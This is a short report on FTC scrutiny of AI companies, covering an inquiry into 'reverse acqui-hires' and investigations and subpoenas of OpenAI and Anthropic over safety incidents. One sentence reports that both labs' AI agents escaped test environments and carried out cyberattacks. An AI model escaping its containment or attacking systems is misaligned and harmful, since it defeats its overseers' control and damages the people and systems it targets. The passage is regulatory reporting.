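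According to a letter by Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, Ferguson announced on 16 January 2026 that the FTC would investigate "reverse acqui-hires", in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. The letter, which cites Google's deal with Windsurf, urged the FTC and the Justice Department to act. Such an investigation could discourage a partner from absorbing a lab's staff, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's in 2023, but it would not affect consent rights or compute commitments.

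The FTC has also begun to examine AI safety separately. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. In October the FTC subpoenaed the two labs for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), which cites an Axios report. Neither CBS article mentions the labs' contracts with their investors.
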